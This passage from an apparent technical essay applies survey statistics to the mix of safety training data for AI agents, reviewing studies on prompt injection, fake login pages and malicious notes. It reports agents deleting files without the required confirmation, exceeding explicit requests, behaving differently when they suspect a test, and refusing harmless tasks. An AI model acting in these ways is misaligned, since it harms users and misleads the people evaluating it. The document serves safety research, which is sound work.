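- a fake pop-up on the screen
- text that looks like a system message or instruction and urges an unauthorised action
- a phishing page that imitates the official website
- login details that have nothing to do with the task, along with a fake login page
- a note that contains malicious instructions next to the real task

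The correct behaviour is safe continuation, which means avoiding the hazard and still doing what the user asked, because the agent can always do both. Both versions share an application and a goal, so the agent can't tell them apart by the kind of task and has to notice the hazard itself.

A separate program checks for the hazard at every step, because the final state may not show it. An agent could type a password into a fake login page, close the page and then finish the task normally. On phishing pages, any click or typing in the page body counts as a trigger, but using the address bar to leave doesn't. For the notes, harmless stand-ins replace the destructive tools and record whether the agent tried to use them. A single trigger sets the reward's safety term to zero, which makes the whole reward zero. A safe attempt that completes half the task can earn 0.5.

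Pairs can't cover requests that are harmful in themselves or tasks the agent can't finish safely. For these, Kang and colleagues assembled by hand a small set of trajectories in which the agent refuses.

### Five mixes compared

The full training set has 2,740 trajectories.

| Group | Tasks generated | Trajectories kept | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (ordinary tasks) | 4,344 | 2,199 | 80% |
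| Risk handling (safe continuation) | 914 | 460 | 17% |
| Refusal | Selected by hand | 81 | 3% |

About half of both the capability tasks and the risk-handling tasks produced a usable trajectory. The proportions in the mix therefore seem to reflect how many tasks the team generated and how many attempts passed its filters more than any target proportions.

The agent learned by imitating these trajectories. Kang and colleagues gave every mix the same number of training steps, so leaving out one group meant repeating the others more often. They tested the trained agents on OSWorld, which has 361 ordinary desktop tasks, and on OS-BLIND, which has 300 tasks with harmless instructions that can lead to harm. Attack avoidance is the share of OS-BLIND tasks in which the harm doesn't happen.

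| Training data | Task success (OSWorld) | Attack avoidance (OS-BLIND) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Capability and risk handling | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Capability and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Capability and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three groups | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Removing the 81 refusals from the full mix cuts attack avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%. Replacing the risk-handling trajectories with more refusals leaves avoidance almost unchanged but lowers task success from 49.7% to 43.2%.

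With tests of this size, each score has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points. The effect of the refusals is far too large to be chance. The 6.5-point loss of task success is less certain, because it is about 1.8 times the standard error of a difference between two independent scores. The smaller gaps could easily be noise. One of them is the full mix's lead on Kang and colleagues' combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the two results (56.8%, against 56.5% without risk handling).

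### Allocating by size

In SCOPE, the size of a group does not predict its effect well. The 81 refusals made a difference of 53 points in attack avoidance, while adding 460 risk-handling trajectories to the capability data raised it by only 6. The refusals are 3% of the trajectories but probably a smaller share of the training examples, because each step of a trajectory is a separate example and refusals tend to be short. If an ordinary trajectory has 15 steps and a refusal has 2, the refusals make up about 0.4% of the examples.

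The extra refusals brought no further gain in avoidance, so the first result alone doesn't justify giving refusals a much larger share. The benefit had levelled off by 81 refusals, and possibly much earlier, since the comparison includes no mix with 20 or 40. Equal quotas would have required about 913 refusals, most of which would probably have added nothing or reduced task success.

Neyman allocation wouldn't have given the right number either. Before training, the model completed 41.8% of the OSWorld tasks and avoided harm in 5.0% of the OS-BLIND tasks, so the standard deviations were about 0.49 and 0.22. If the two kinds of task were equally common, the rule would give hazardous tasks less than half as many episodes as ordinary ones. Yet training on the full mix raised attack avoidance by 61 percentage points and task success by 8. The standard deviation measures how much outcomes currently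 vary, but a developer who trains by imitation needs to know how much a few more examples would change the agent's behaviour.

These results don't show that 3% is enough for every safety group. Kang and colleagues point out that the original model could already refuse, but had never learned when to stop as a desktop agent. A few examples may be enough to extend an existing ability to a new setting, but teaching a model to find a safe route around an unfamiliar hazard may take many more.

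### What the safety score leaves out

The OS-BLIND score includes attacks that the agent avoided only by failing at the task. It also counts a refusal the same as safe continuation, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The instructions in this test are harmless, so refusing is often not what the user would want. The large effect of the refusal data suggests that the agent avoided many of the attacks by refusing.

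The OSWorld results show that the agent doesn't refuse everything. But OSWorld tasks are ordinary, so they don't test what the agent does when it notices a hazard it could work around. This makes the comparison unfair to the risk-handling data, which is mainly meant to teach the agent to continue safely. A fairer test would count how many new hazardous tasks the agent completes without triggering the hazard. SCOPE's own scoring programs and hazard detectors could measure this.

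The comparison also covers only imitation. Kang and colleagues later trained the agent with reinforcement learning on 961 capability tasks and no hazardous ones, so the safety term in the reward had no effect. Task success rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while attack avoidance fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, a difference of 6 tasks out of 300. Most of the caution remained, which is encouraging, but the run was short, with at most 100 updates of 32 rollouts each. A longer run without hazards might reduce it further.

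### The same ratio with more data

A ratio such as 80:17:3 omits the amount of data, which also matters. In *ToolSafety*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained tool-using agents by imitation on 20,000 helpful examples and between 100 and 10,000 safety examples. They tested the agents on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts.

The agent's score on harmless tasks hardly changed with up to about 1,000 safety examples, then fell as more were added. At 1,000, the score for completing harmful tasks was already down to 8.6%, but the agent refused 14.8% of the harmless ones. Xie and colleagues then kept the 20:1 ratio and used ten times as much of both kinds of data. The harm score fell to 5.0%, and the number of harmless tasks refused fell from 26 to 4, or 2.3%. They suggest that the smaller set had too few helpful examples for the agent to learn to use its tools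 properly. Each pass over the larger set also included ten times as many examples, so the longer training may explain part of the improvement.

This is a more detailed test of proportions than SCOPE's, but it treats all safety data as one group. The full dataset has three groups of safety data: 5,668 cases in which the user asks for something harmful, 4,311 in which a harmless request leads a tool to return harmful content, and 4,311 longer versions of those tool cases. Filtering largely determined these sizes. An automatic check kept 65% of the harmful requests and 80% of the tool cases, so the ratio of harmful requests to tool cases fell from 1.6 to 1.3.

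Separating the groups still seems worthwhile, because caution about harmful requests doesn't reliably carry over to harmful tool results. A model trained on an older dataset, ToolAlign, refused 82% of harmful requests but only 33% of tool cases. The same model trained on ToolSafety refused 95% and 93%, although each figure comes from only 55 test cases. Every safety example in ToolSafety ends in a refusal, so these results don't show whether the model can continue a task safely.

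### Gains in one group, losses in another

The allocation formulas treat each stratum separately, but an agent uses the same model weights in all of them. Training on one kind of hazard can therefore change how the agent handles another.

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) divides user requests into three classes: benign, malicious and sensitive. The agent should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive ones. Tools have the same three classes. The team started with 20,000 generated user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs, then filtered the data and balanced the classes, which amounts to roughly equal quotas.

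The main comparison is between agents trained only on threats from users and agents also trained on threats from tools. A higher score means a safer agent in both columns.

| Model size | Training | Public test of user threats | Team's test of malicious tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | User threats | 69.9 | 44.8 |
| 7 billion | User and tool threats | 50.1 | 92.5 |
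| 14 billion | None | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| 14 billion | User threats | 88.8 | 10.9 |
| 14 billion | User and tool threats | 43.5 | 94.6 |

Adding the tool threats made both agents much better at handling malicious tools, but the larger agent lost about four-fifths of its earlier gain on the public test of user threats. The loss hardly appeared on the team's own test of malicious requests, where both agents still scored above 99. A developer who tested only on scenarios like the training data would have missed the loss.

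Training on one group of scenarios also made the agent less safe in another group that the training left out. On InjecAgent, a public test of attacks hidden in tool results, the 14-billion-parameter model's vulnerability score rose from 12.4 to 51.4 after training on user threats alone, and fell to 3.0 once the training included tool threats.

Equal quotas also didn't guarantee that the agents stayed useful. On a standard test of ordinary tool calls, the smaller agent's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3% after the combined training, and the larger one's fell from 95.5% to 67.3%. Sha and colleagues didn't vary the proportions, so it's unclear whether a larger benign class would have prevented these drops.

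Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, studied the same trade-off by removing whole groups of examples. Their dataset has 18,749 examples, of which 14,739 are harmful and benign requests they generated and 4,010 (21%) are ordinary tool tasks from two public datasets. They chose the ratio of harmful to benign requests after pilot experiments, then cut the data to fit it.

Training on the full set by imitation raised a 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 21.6% to 85.8%, and its score on the harmless tasks from 53.4% to 64.2%. When the benign requests were left out of training, the score on harmless tasks was only about 35%. Leaving out the harmful requests instead brought the score on harmful tasks back up almost to its original level. Removing the public data changed the scores only slightly, but the agent refused more tasks of both kinds,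 probably because a smaller share of the remaining data was harmless.

These tests show that the agent needs both kinds of request, but not how many of each. The best ratio probably also depends on the model, since three models trained on the same AgentAlign data refused 2.8%, 5.7% and 12.5% of the harmless tasks.

### A mix with 5% harmless tasks

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used almost the opposite of SCOPE's proportions. Of its 2,353 scenarios, 2,000 (85%) are harmful, 118 (5%) are benign, and 235 (10%) are sensitive, meaning legitimate tasks in which a mistake could easily cause harm.

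The agent still kept most of its skill. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter model's average risk score on four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score on ordinary tool calls fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. A likely reason is that the model could already use tools well and only had to keep that ability. SCOPE's training, by contrast, also had to make the agent better at desktop tasks, which required many ordinary examples. The training method may also matter, since reinforcement learning trains the agent on its own attempts instead of making it copy another model's.

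The reward also differs between the three types of scenario. Loye and colleagues score each rollout on how safely the agent chose its tools, what information it passed to them, whether its final answer was safe and how helpful it was. Helpfulness has a weight of 0 in harmful scenarios, 2.5 in sensitive ones and 3 in benign ones, while safe tool choice has weights of 3, 2.5 and 0.5. These weights affect which rollouts score highest within a group, so a developer has to set them as well as the sampling rates.

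The paper's ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a method) cover the reward but not the mix. With the same scenarios and learning method, a simpler reward based on refusals and tool calls resulted in an average risk of 24.2%, compared with 15.9% for the full reward. Another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lost all ability to make tool calls in all three training runs with the simpler reward, but became slightly better at them with the full reward. A mix that works with one reward may therefore fail with another.

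### Letting failures set the mix

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, don't fix the proportions in advance. Their method, FATE, works in rounds:

1. The agent attempts a set of benign tasks, legitimate tasks under attack and harmful requests.
2. For each failure, the agent proposes eight corrected versions of what it did.
3. Automatic checks score each correction for security, usefulness, unnecessary refusal and valid use of tools. The method discards corrections that fall below minimum scores, and any that another correction matches or beats on every measure.
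4. The agent trains on 2,048 of the remaining corrections, first by imitation and then with a method similar to GRPO.

A group's share of the data then depends roughly on how many tasks it has, how often the agent fails them and how often a correction passes the checks. The mix therefore adapts as the agent improves, but a group's share shrinks faster than under Neyman allocation as its failures become rarer. If two equally large groups have failure rates of 50% and 1%, the first produces 50 times as many failures to correct, whereas Neyman allocation would give it about five times as many episodes. However severe a hazard is, it contributes no data if the agent never finds an acceptable correction.

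After two rounds, attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 54.0% of the time, down from 81.2%. The agent completed 39.2% of the legitimate tasks under attack, up from 13.2%. Yin and colleagues then changed how the method selects corrections. When it optimised for safety alone, attacks succeeded about as often (55.2%), but the agent completed only 28.6% of the tasks. SCOPE's extra refusals likewise reduced useful work without improving safety. When the method skipped scoring the corrections, attacks succeeded 62.1% of the time and the agent completed 28.1% of the tasks. These tests compare ways of choosing corrections and don't show how many each group should get.

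### How developers choose the proportions

None of the papers discussed here describes using Neyman allocation or any other formal rule to set safety sampling rates. The teams used simpler methods, and most teams tested something other than the proportions.

| Study | What determined the proportions | What the tests changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | The number of tasks generated and the filters | Which groups to include, and extra refusals |
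| Xie and colleagues | The filters, for the three safety groups | The total amount of safety data |
| Sha and colleagues | Balanced classes | Whether to include tool threats |
| Zhang and colleagues (AgentAlign) | Pilot experiments | Which groups to include |
| Loye and colleagues | A preset split close to 85:10:5 | The reward |
| Yin and colleagues | The agent's current failures and the filters | How to select corrections |

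In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on the 34,100 safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe examples that their generation and review process produced.

Leaving the proportions to a filter is risky because filters tend to remove the hardest cases. If a model completes 80% of the tasks with a fake pop-up but only 20% of those with a malicious note, equal numbers of generated tasks will produce four times as many pop-up trajectories as note trajectories. The agent then gets the least practice with the hazard that is hardest to handle. A developer can avoid this by setting quotas for the trajectories that pass the filters and generating more tasks until each quota is met.

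Nobody simply applies the survey formulas, because they require stratum shares, which are hard to measure for rare hazards, and don't account for the effects of one group on another. They still rest on the useful idea that, at the best split, moving a few examples from one group to another should not improve the result. A developer could test a split by retraining with slightly different proportions and comparing scores that weight failures by severity.

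Comparing training mixes is expensive because each mix requires its own training run and detecting small differences requires large tests. Each mix would need about 1,900 independent test tasks, more than six times as many as OS-BLIND contains, for a 3-point difference in SCOPE's attack avoidance to exceed the 95% margin of error. Running every mix on the same tasks would reduce that number. Even so, with tests of the current size, developers can detect that a group is missing from the mix much more easily than they can decide whether it should make up 3% or 5% of the data.

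## Generating scenarios for groups that have few

Building the 625 scenarios for deleted home directories by hand would be expensive, but language models can write scenarios for a few cents each. It is harder to make the scenarios differ from one another and resemble real work. Otherwise, the agent can learn very little from a stratum even if it meets its quota.

### From three labels to a finished record

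The pipeline for *AgentDoG*, the guard model that Liu and colleagues trained, starts with the labels and writes a scenario to fit them:

1. A program draws one category from each of the three axes (risk source, failure mode and harm). It also decides whether the agent in the record will handle the risk safely, and it picks some candidate tools.
2. A planning model designs a task for those tools and works out how the risk could arise naturally. It then writes a plan that lists the steps and the exact point where the risk enters.
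3. Other models act out the plan. One writes the user's request, one plays the agent and one plays the tools. The request is harmful only if the plan places the risk there. Otherwise the trouble comes later, for example in a tool's output.
4. A program removes records with missing steps or unreadable tool calls. Rules and a language model then check that the record matches its three labels and that an unsafe record visibly leads to harm.

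Suppose the program draws corrupted tool output, failure to check that output, and functional harm. The planner might write a clean-up task in which a disk scanner wrongly lists family photos as temporary files. In an unsafe record, the agent deletes everything on the list, while in a safe one it opens a few files first and notices the mistake.

About 52% of the records passed the checks. Liu and colleagues used these records to fine-tune guard models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which only classify finished records.

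An acting agent needs more than such a record, because the record contains tool outputs only for the actions in the plan. A developer could replay the record up to the point where the risk enters and train the agent on its next action. But if the agent then did something outside the plan, such as searching for a backup, the record would have no result to return. Reinforcement learning requires tools that can respond to whatever the agent tries.

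### Running the tools or imitating them

One solution is to write the tools as working programs. In *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads an ordinary task and infers what kind of system it belongs to, such as a hotel booking service. It lists what the system stores and which rules apply, then turns the list into a Python program whose functions are the agent's tools. A second model tries valid and invalid inputs, and a third checks whether the results obey the rules.

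Other models then write a starting state, a task and programs that check the final state. To add a hazard, the pipeline looks for text that an outsider could change and that the agent will read during its normal work, such as a note in a customer's file. It then adds a prompt injection to that text. Each hazardous scenario therefore has a clean counterpart with the same task.

Mou and colleagues started with 191 working environments, but only 88 had a suitable place on the agent's usual path for an attack. They used 60 for training and 28 for testing. Combining five tasks per training environment with six styles of attack gave 1,800 candidates, of which 1,040 (58%) passed the final checks.

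They report average costs of about 59 cents per environment, 3 cents per task and 5 cents per attack. At those prices, the training set cost roughly $190, or 18 cents per usable scenario. This includes training environments that they later dropped, but not the researchers' time. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave $200 as the low end for a task, about a thousand times as much per scenario, although those tasks may be much more elaborate.

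The other solution is to have a language model simulate the tools, such as a terminal, a bank or a social network. Nobody has to program them, so this approach suits a stratum whose tools are hard to rebuild. Mou and colleagues object that the model's responses vary from run to run, which makes tests hard to repeat and training less reliable.

This variation is a particular problem for GRPO, which compares attempts at the same scenario. Suppose an agent deletes a whole folder in all eight rollouts, but the model that simulates the disk puts family photos in that folder in only two of them. Those two rollouts get a reward of 0 and the other six get 1, although the agent behaved identically. Giving the simulator a fixed list of files before the rollouts start would reduce this noise.

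Working programs also have limits. Unlike SCOPE's hazard detectors, *ToolHazard*'s checks cover only the final state, so they can miss harm that occurs earlier.

Mou and colleagues trained two acting agents, first by imitating successful runs in clean environments and then with GRPO. The reward was the score for the user's task minus the score for the attacker's task. The table compares this training with the same kind of training without attacks. AgentDojo is a separate public test of prompt injection.

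| Model and training | Attack success, *ToolHazard* test | Tasks completed, *ToolHazard* test | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, none | 25.1% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| 4 billion, clean only | 32.4% | 68.9% | 13.1% | 40.1% |
| 4 billion, with attacks | 22.8% | 70.7% | 7.2% | 41.7% |
| 8 billion, none | 36.1% | 67.6% | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| 8 billion, clean only | 19.3% | 73.9% | 27.1% | 46.5% |
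| 8 billion, with attacks | 18.1% | 75.9% | 18.3% | 52.1% |

The hazardous scenarios helped by very different amounts on the two tests. On *ToolHazard*'s own test, clean training alone gave the larger model 16.8 of its 18 points of improvement. On AgentDojo, it gave about 2 of 11 points. Clean training made the smaller model more vulnerable on *ToolHazard*'s test, probably because the model got better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

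### Working backwards from the damage

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAgent*, chose imitated tools. An earlier version of their paper, *Automating Safety Enhancement for LLM-based Agents with Synthetic Risk Scenarios* (2025), calls the method AutoSafe. It describes every risk in three parts:

- The **outcome** is the irreversible harm. There are ten types, including data loss, financial loss and privacy leaks.
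- The **trigger** is the action that causes the harm, such as a command that wipes the disk.
- The **scenario** is the user's instruction together with everything the agent has done and seen before the trigger.

The pipeline starts by pairing each set of tools with the harm an agent could do with them. For example, an agent with only a terminal could lose data, while one that also has a Twitter account could leak it too. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then writes an instruction, which may be ordinary, vague or malicious.

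An agent attempts the instruction while GPT-4o simulates the tools. In an adversarial mode, the simulator has information about the harm the pipeline targets and writes a hazard into the results. For example, when a user asks the agent to post the contents of a file on Twitter, the ordinary simulator makes up a cheerful sentence for the file, while the adversarial one makes up a remark about the user's income and an insult aimed at a colleague.

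GPT-4o also judges each action. The run ends at the first unsafe action, and the instruction and history up to that point become a scenario. The agent then receives written criticism and tries again until the judge accepts its action. The training data pairs scenarios with safe actions, which the agent learns to imitate.

The dataset has more than 600 scenarios. Each one cost about 10 cents and took about one minute to generate, on average. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models with it and measured how often each model's next action was safe. The table gives averages over the four.

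| Test | Scenarios | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios from the same pipeline | 50 | 18.7% | 67.5% | 48.8 |
| Scenarios based on ToolEmu, an older test | 50 | 27.0% | 68.5% | 41.5 |
| Cases from real systems | 32 | 36.0% | 64.9% | 28.9 |

The average gain on the two synthetic tests is about 45 percentage points. The gain on real cases is smaller, mainly because the untrained models scored higher on them. After training, the scores on all three tests are within 4 points of each other. This is encouraging evidence that practice with imitated tools carries over to real cases, although with 32 cases, each model's score has a standard error of more than 8 points.

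The pipeline keeps only situations in which an agent has already acted unsafely, so the low starting scores don't measure how often these models fail in ordinary use. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may start much higher.

When people checked the results on the two synthetic tests, all four models completed more tasks after training, so they weren't simply refusing. The safety scores depend more heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the training scenarios, simulated the tools and judged the actions. Its agreement with people on safety, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.51, compared with 0.63 between people.

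Some strata also fill slowly if a developer keeps only scenarios in which an agent has failed. If an agent fails in 2% of its runs, collecting 300 scenarios takes about 15,000 runs. A developer who uses reinforcement learning can avoid this by keeping every set-up in which serious damage is plausible, whether or not an agent has already caused it.

### An equal quota for every group

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sets the size of each group in advance. This benchmark for finished agents has 16 risk subcategories with 67 scenarios each, or 1,072 in total.

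Each subcategory has a scenario family, a written specification that generated scenarios must follow. It describes how the failure happens, what the agent may and may not do, which tools to provide, how a simulated user will apply pressure, and what counts as safe or unsafe.

For example, one family covers agents that mistake a question for permission to act. In one scenario, a user whose workspace is almost full asks for a list of old files that might be worth removing. The user then urges the agent to delete the largest ones without checking each file. Gemini 2.5 Flash deleted them, although its instructions required explicit confirmation.

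Experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each family. GPT-5.4 used the specification and these examples to write 100 more, and a filter selected 60 of them. The quota therefore counts only scenarios that passed the filter.

Two annotators reviewed 160 of the 960 generated scenarios and, in 95.9% of their judgements, rated the label, realism and tools as at least acceptable. They reviewed the first ten scenarios that the filter retained in each subcategory, so the remaining scenarios may be worse if the filter ranked the best ones first.

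Across 12 models, 77.9% of episodes that tested misleading context were unsafe, compared with 47.1% of all episodes. But 67 scenarios are too few to detect a rare failure reliably. An agent that fails in 2% of scenarios would pass all 67 about 26% of the time. The equal split also gives flattery of the user as many scenarios as dangerous actions.

### Filters that keep the easy cases

To get 300 usable scenarios, a developer needs 375 candidates if 80% pass the filter and 1,500 if 20% do. A quota counted after filtering evens out the sizes of the strata, but it doesn't control the mix of scenarios within each one.

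Suppose a stratum starts with 300 easy candidates and 300 hard ones, and the filter passes 80% of the easy and 20% of the hard. The developer gets 300 usable scenarios, but 240 are easy and 60 are hard. To get 150 of each, the developer would need about 188 easy candidates and 750 hard ones.

Filters can unintentionally favour easy cases. *AgentDoG*'s pipeline uses a language model to check whether each record matches its labels. A checker that misses malicious tools, as GPT-5.4 usually did, would reject correctly labelled scenarios about them as mislabelled.

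*ToolHazard* keeps only attacks that the agent would meet on its usual path through a task. This removes scenarios in which nothing happens, but it also removes hazards that appear only when the agent takes an unusual route. Such a filter could discard cases like GPT-5.6's deletions of home directories.

One remedy is to repair rejected scenarios. *OpenART* (2026), a system for testing agents, returns a failed scenario to its planner and admits it only after it passes every check. This should preserve more hard cases, provided the planner doesn't fix them by making them simpler.

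Another approach is to filter for difficulty directly. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which also tests finished agents, a planner revises any scenario that a model handles well, for example by adding a time limit, until a model fails or the planner runs out of attempts. The final set includes only scenarios that at least one leading model fails and at least one passes. The second condition confirms that the task is possible.

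A developer should be careful with this rule in a severe stratum, where they may want to reduce even a 1% failure rate. If five models each fail a scenario 1% of the time and each tries it once, all five will pass about 95% of the time, and the filter will discard the scenario.

Human reviewers can save some hard cases if they concentrate on the ones that automatic judges label differently. Liu and colleagues did this for a 500-record version of the benchmark they used to test their guard model. Four models from different companies classified each record as safe or unsafe. Their labels matched for 273 records and differed for 227. People checked only a random 20% of the matching records, about 55, and found no errors. Two experts independently reviewed every record with differing labels, and a third settled any disagreement between them.

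This took about 510 reviews, not counting the third expert's, while reviewing everything twice would have taken 1,000. The main risk is an error that all four models share. If 12 of the 273 undisputed verdicts were wrong, a random check of 55 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. The split also depended only on the safe-or-unsafe verdict, so a record that the models agreed was unsafe went into the lightly checked group even if they chose the wrong risk source. A developer who uses the labels for sampling should treat disagreement about the category as a dispute too.

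### A thousand versions of twenty scenarios

Generated scenarios often share a template, with different names, files and amounts. An agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others, so each new version adds less information than an independent scenario would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Suppose there are n scenarios, with m from each template, and scenarios from different templates are independent. Let S² be the variance of one scenario's outcome, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two scenarios from the same template.

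The variance of the average outcome is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of S². Each scenario also has m − 1 others from its template, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of ρS². Therefore

variance = [nS² + n(m − 1)ρS²] / n² = (S²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the scenarios were independent, the variance would be S²/n. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the number of independent scenarios that would produce the same variance. With 1,000 scenarios from 20 templates, m is 50. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 scenarios give the same variance as about 64 independent ones.

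| Templates | Versions of each | Total scenarios | Design effect | Equivalent independent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 15.7 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 150.7 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 |

Writing more templates is much more effective than writing more versions of each one, which soon adds little. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.3 between versions of the same template, the equivalent number of independent scenarios cannot exceed 20/0.3, or about 67.

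The 0.3 is an example, but a developer can estimate the real value by running the agent on several versions of each template. If the agent fails 20% of the time overall, a correlation of 0.3 means that failure rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across templates, so the agent rarely fails on some and often fails on others.

*ToolHazard*'s 1,040 training scenarios come from 60 environments, or about 17 each. If the correlation between scenarios from the same environment were also 0.3, the full set would be equivalent to about 176 independent scenarios. Mou and colleagues don't report a correlation, and it could be much lower, since each environment has five tasks and up to six styles of attack.

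These figures describe how precisely a developer can estimate a failure rate. The same formula applies to the noise in a training update, but ρ is then the correlation between the updates from two versions. That could be higher or lower than the correlation between their outcomes.

Jia and colleagues limit repetition by rejecting candidates that are too similar and capping the number from any one field of work. This works for scenarios with similar wording or settings, but scenarios can look different and still test the same thing. In three of their published examples, which involve a software release, a medical referral and a contract, the agent must notice that someone's approval is still pending. An agent could handle all three correctly by learning to stop whenever it sees the word "pending".

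### Learning to spot the test

A shortcut like this is most harmful when it exists only in the synthetic scenarios. Suppose a generator always puts the photos at risk in a folder named "irreplaceable_memories". An agent can get the full reward by avoiding folders with such names, without learning to check what it is about to delete. On a real disk, the photos may be in a folder named "2009".

Even a careful pipeline can let such cues through. Jia and colleagues give the tools neutral descriptions, hide their risk levels from the agent and check for leaks. Yet the agent can see tool names, and in two of their example episodes it calls a tool named "generated_risky_decision_tool". An agent trained on these scenarios could do well by avoiding any tool with "risky" in its name.

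Measurements of finished models suggest that they sometimes behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks that range from answering a single message to controlling a simulated robot step by step. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-message episodes and 6% of step-by-step ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it appeared to suspect a test, compared with 39% of the others. Two other open models showed a difference in the same direction.

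This correlation has more than one possible explanation, since an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion didn't always lead to caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then poured the liquid anyway because it thought the test required it. The result also doesn't show that training on synthetic scenarios taught the models to look for signs of a test.

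More realistic surroundings can also change what an agent does. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an automated auditor that tests command-line agents. When the auditor could create a realistic working context, with ordinary files and internal company applications, the overall harm score rose from 82.1 to 85.9, and a measure of how far the agent went beyond explicit requests rose from 29.6 to 55.2. The new applications also gave the agent more opportunities to act, which may explain part of these increases.

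*ANCHOR*'s method of writing the files would also be useful in training. One model reads the scenario and extracts only the person's job, industry and everyday tools. A second model writes the files from that description and is never shown the hazard, so it can't put hints about the hazard in the files.

A model could suspect a test from the task alone, however good the files are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in practice.

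Paired scenarios can also make a cue useless. If half of the folders named "irreplaceable_memories" hold only duplicates that the user wants to delete, the agent can't earn a high reward by avoiding every folder with that name. SCOPE's pairs share a goal and an application for the same reason. A developer could look for remaining cues by training a simple classifier to separate hazardous scenarios from harmless ones using only file names, tool names and length. If the classifier does better than chance, the agent could learn to use the same cues.

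*ToolHazard*'s pairs differ only in the attacker's instruction, but its wording can become a cue. Mou and colleagues tested for this by training the larger model on three styles of attack and testing it on the other three. Without training, 37.2% of the attacks succeeded. Clean training reduced this to 28.8%, training on the three other styles to 26.9%, and training on all six to 25.5%. The test covers only 87 tasks, so the small advantage of training on the other styles over clean training could easily be chance. AgentDojo shows a larger benefit from training on attacks, but it uses one of the styles from the training set.

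Keeping some tools out of training helps show whether an agent has learned to recognize the danger or only the tools. Liu and colleagues tested their guard model on records built from a library of 2,292 tools, none of which appeared in its training data. For acting agents, Mou and colleagues kept whole environments out of training, which changes the data and the tasks as well as the tools.

Zhou and colleagues went further and left whole types of harm out of training. Their agents' safety scores on the missing types were about 28 points higher than before training, and only 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than those of agents that had practised with every type. Caution therefore seems to carry over from one kind of harm to another. But the missing types came from the same list of ten outcomes and the same simulator as the rest, so the test doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought to list.

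## When a hazard belongs to no group

A hazard that nobody thought to list is an example of what survey statisticians call undercoverage, in which the sampling list leaves out part of the population. A telephone survey, for example, misses people who have no phone, and calling more people who do have one won't correct the result.

### How large the error is

Suppose the strata cover all of an agent's real use except a fraction W₀. Let A be the average outcome in the covered cases and B the average outcome in the omitted ones. The true average is

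(1 − W₀) × A + W₀ × B

A tester who samples only from the strata can learn A but not B. Even a perfect estimate of A therefore differs from the true average by

error = A − [(1 − W₀) × A + W₀ × B] = W₀ × (A − B)

The error equals the omitted share multiplied by the difference between the average results for covered and omitted cases. It doesn't depend on the number of episodes in each stratum, so reallocating episodes among the listed strata or adding more can't reduce it. Adding episodes does make the tester more confident in the wrong estimate.

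Omitting a few cases does little harm if they resemble the rest, but severe hazards usually differ from the rest. In the earlier file example, the three strata have an expected harm of 0.599 units per task. Suppose they cover 99.9% of tasks, and in the remaining 0.1% the agent could delete the user's whole home directory. It does so in 20% of those tasks, and each failure counts as 10,000 units of harm, 100 times as much as a deletion without a backup.

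| Part of real use | Share | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Contribution to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed strata | 99.9% | 2.30% | 1 to 100 | 0.598 |
| Omitted tasks | 0.1% | 20% | 10,000 | 2.000 |
| All tasks | 100% | 2.32% | | 2.598 |

The one task in a thousand that belongs to no group causes 77% of the harm. With the best allocation of 1,000 episodes among the groups, the tester would estimate the expected harm at about 0.60, with a 95% margin of error of 0.05, when the true figure is 2.60. With 100,000 episodes, the margin would shrink to 0.005, but the estimate would still be too low by 2.00.

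The problem can't be detected from the overall failure rate, because the omitted tasks raise it by only 0.02 percentage points, much less than the standard error of any allocation in the earlier example.

The omitted tasks contribute nothing to the training updates, so the agent's behaviour on them changes only through what it learns from other tasks. Suppose training cuts the harm in the listed strata by 90%. If none of that improvement carries over to the omitted tasks, total harm falls from 2.60 to 2.06, or by 21%. If all of it carries over, the total falls to 0.26.

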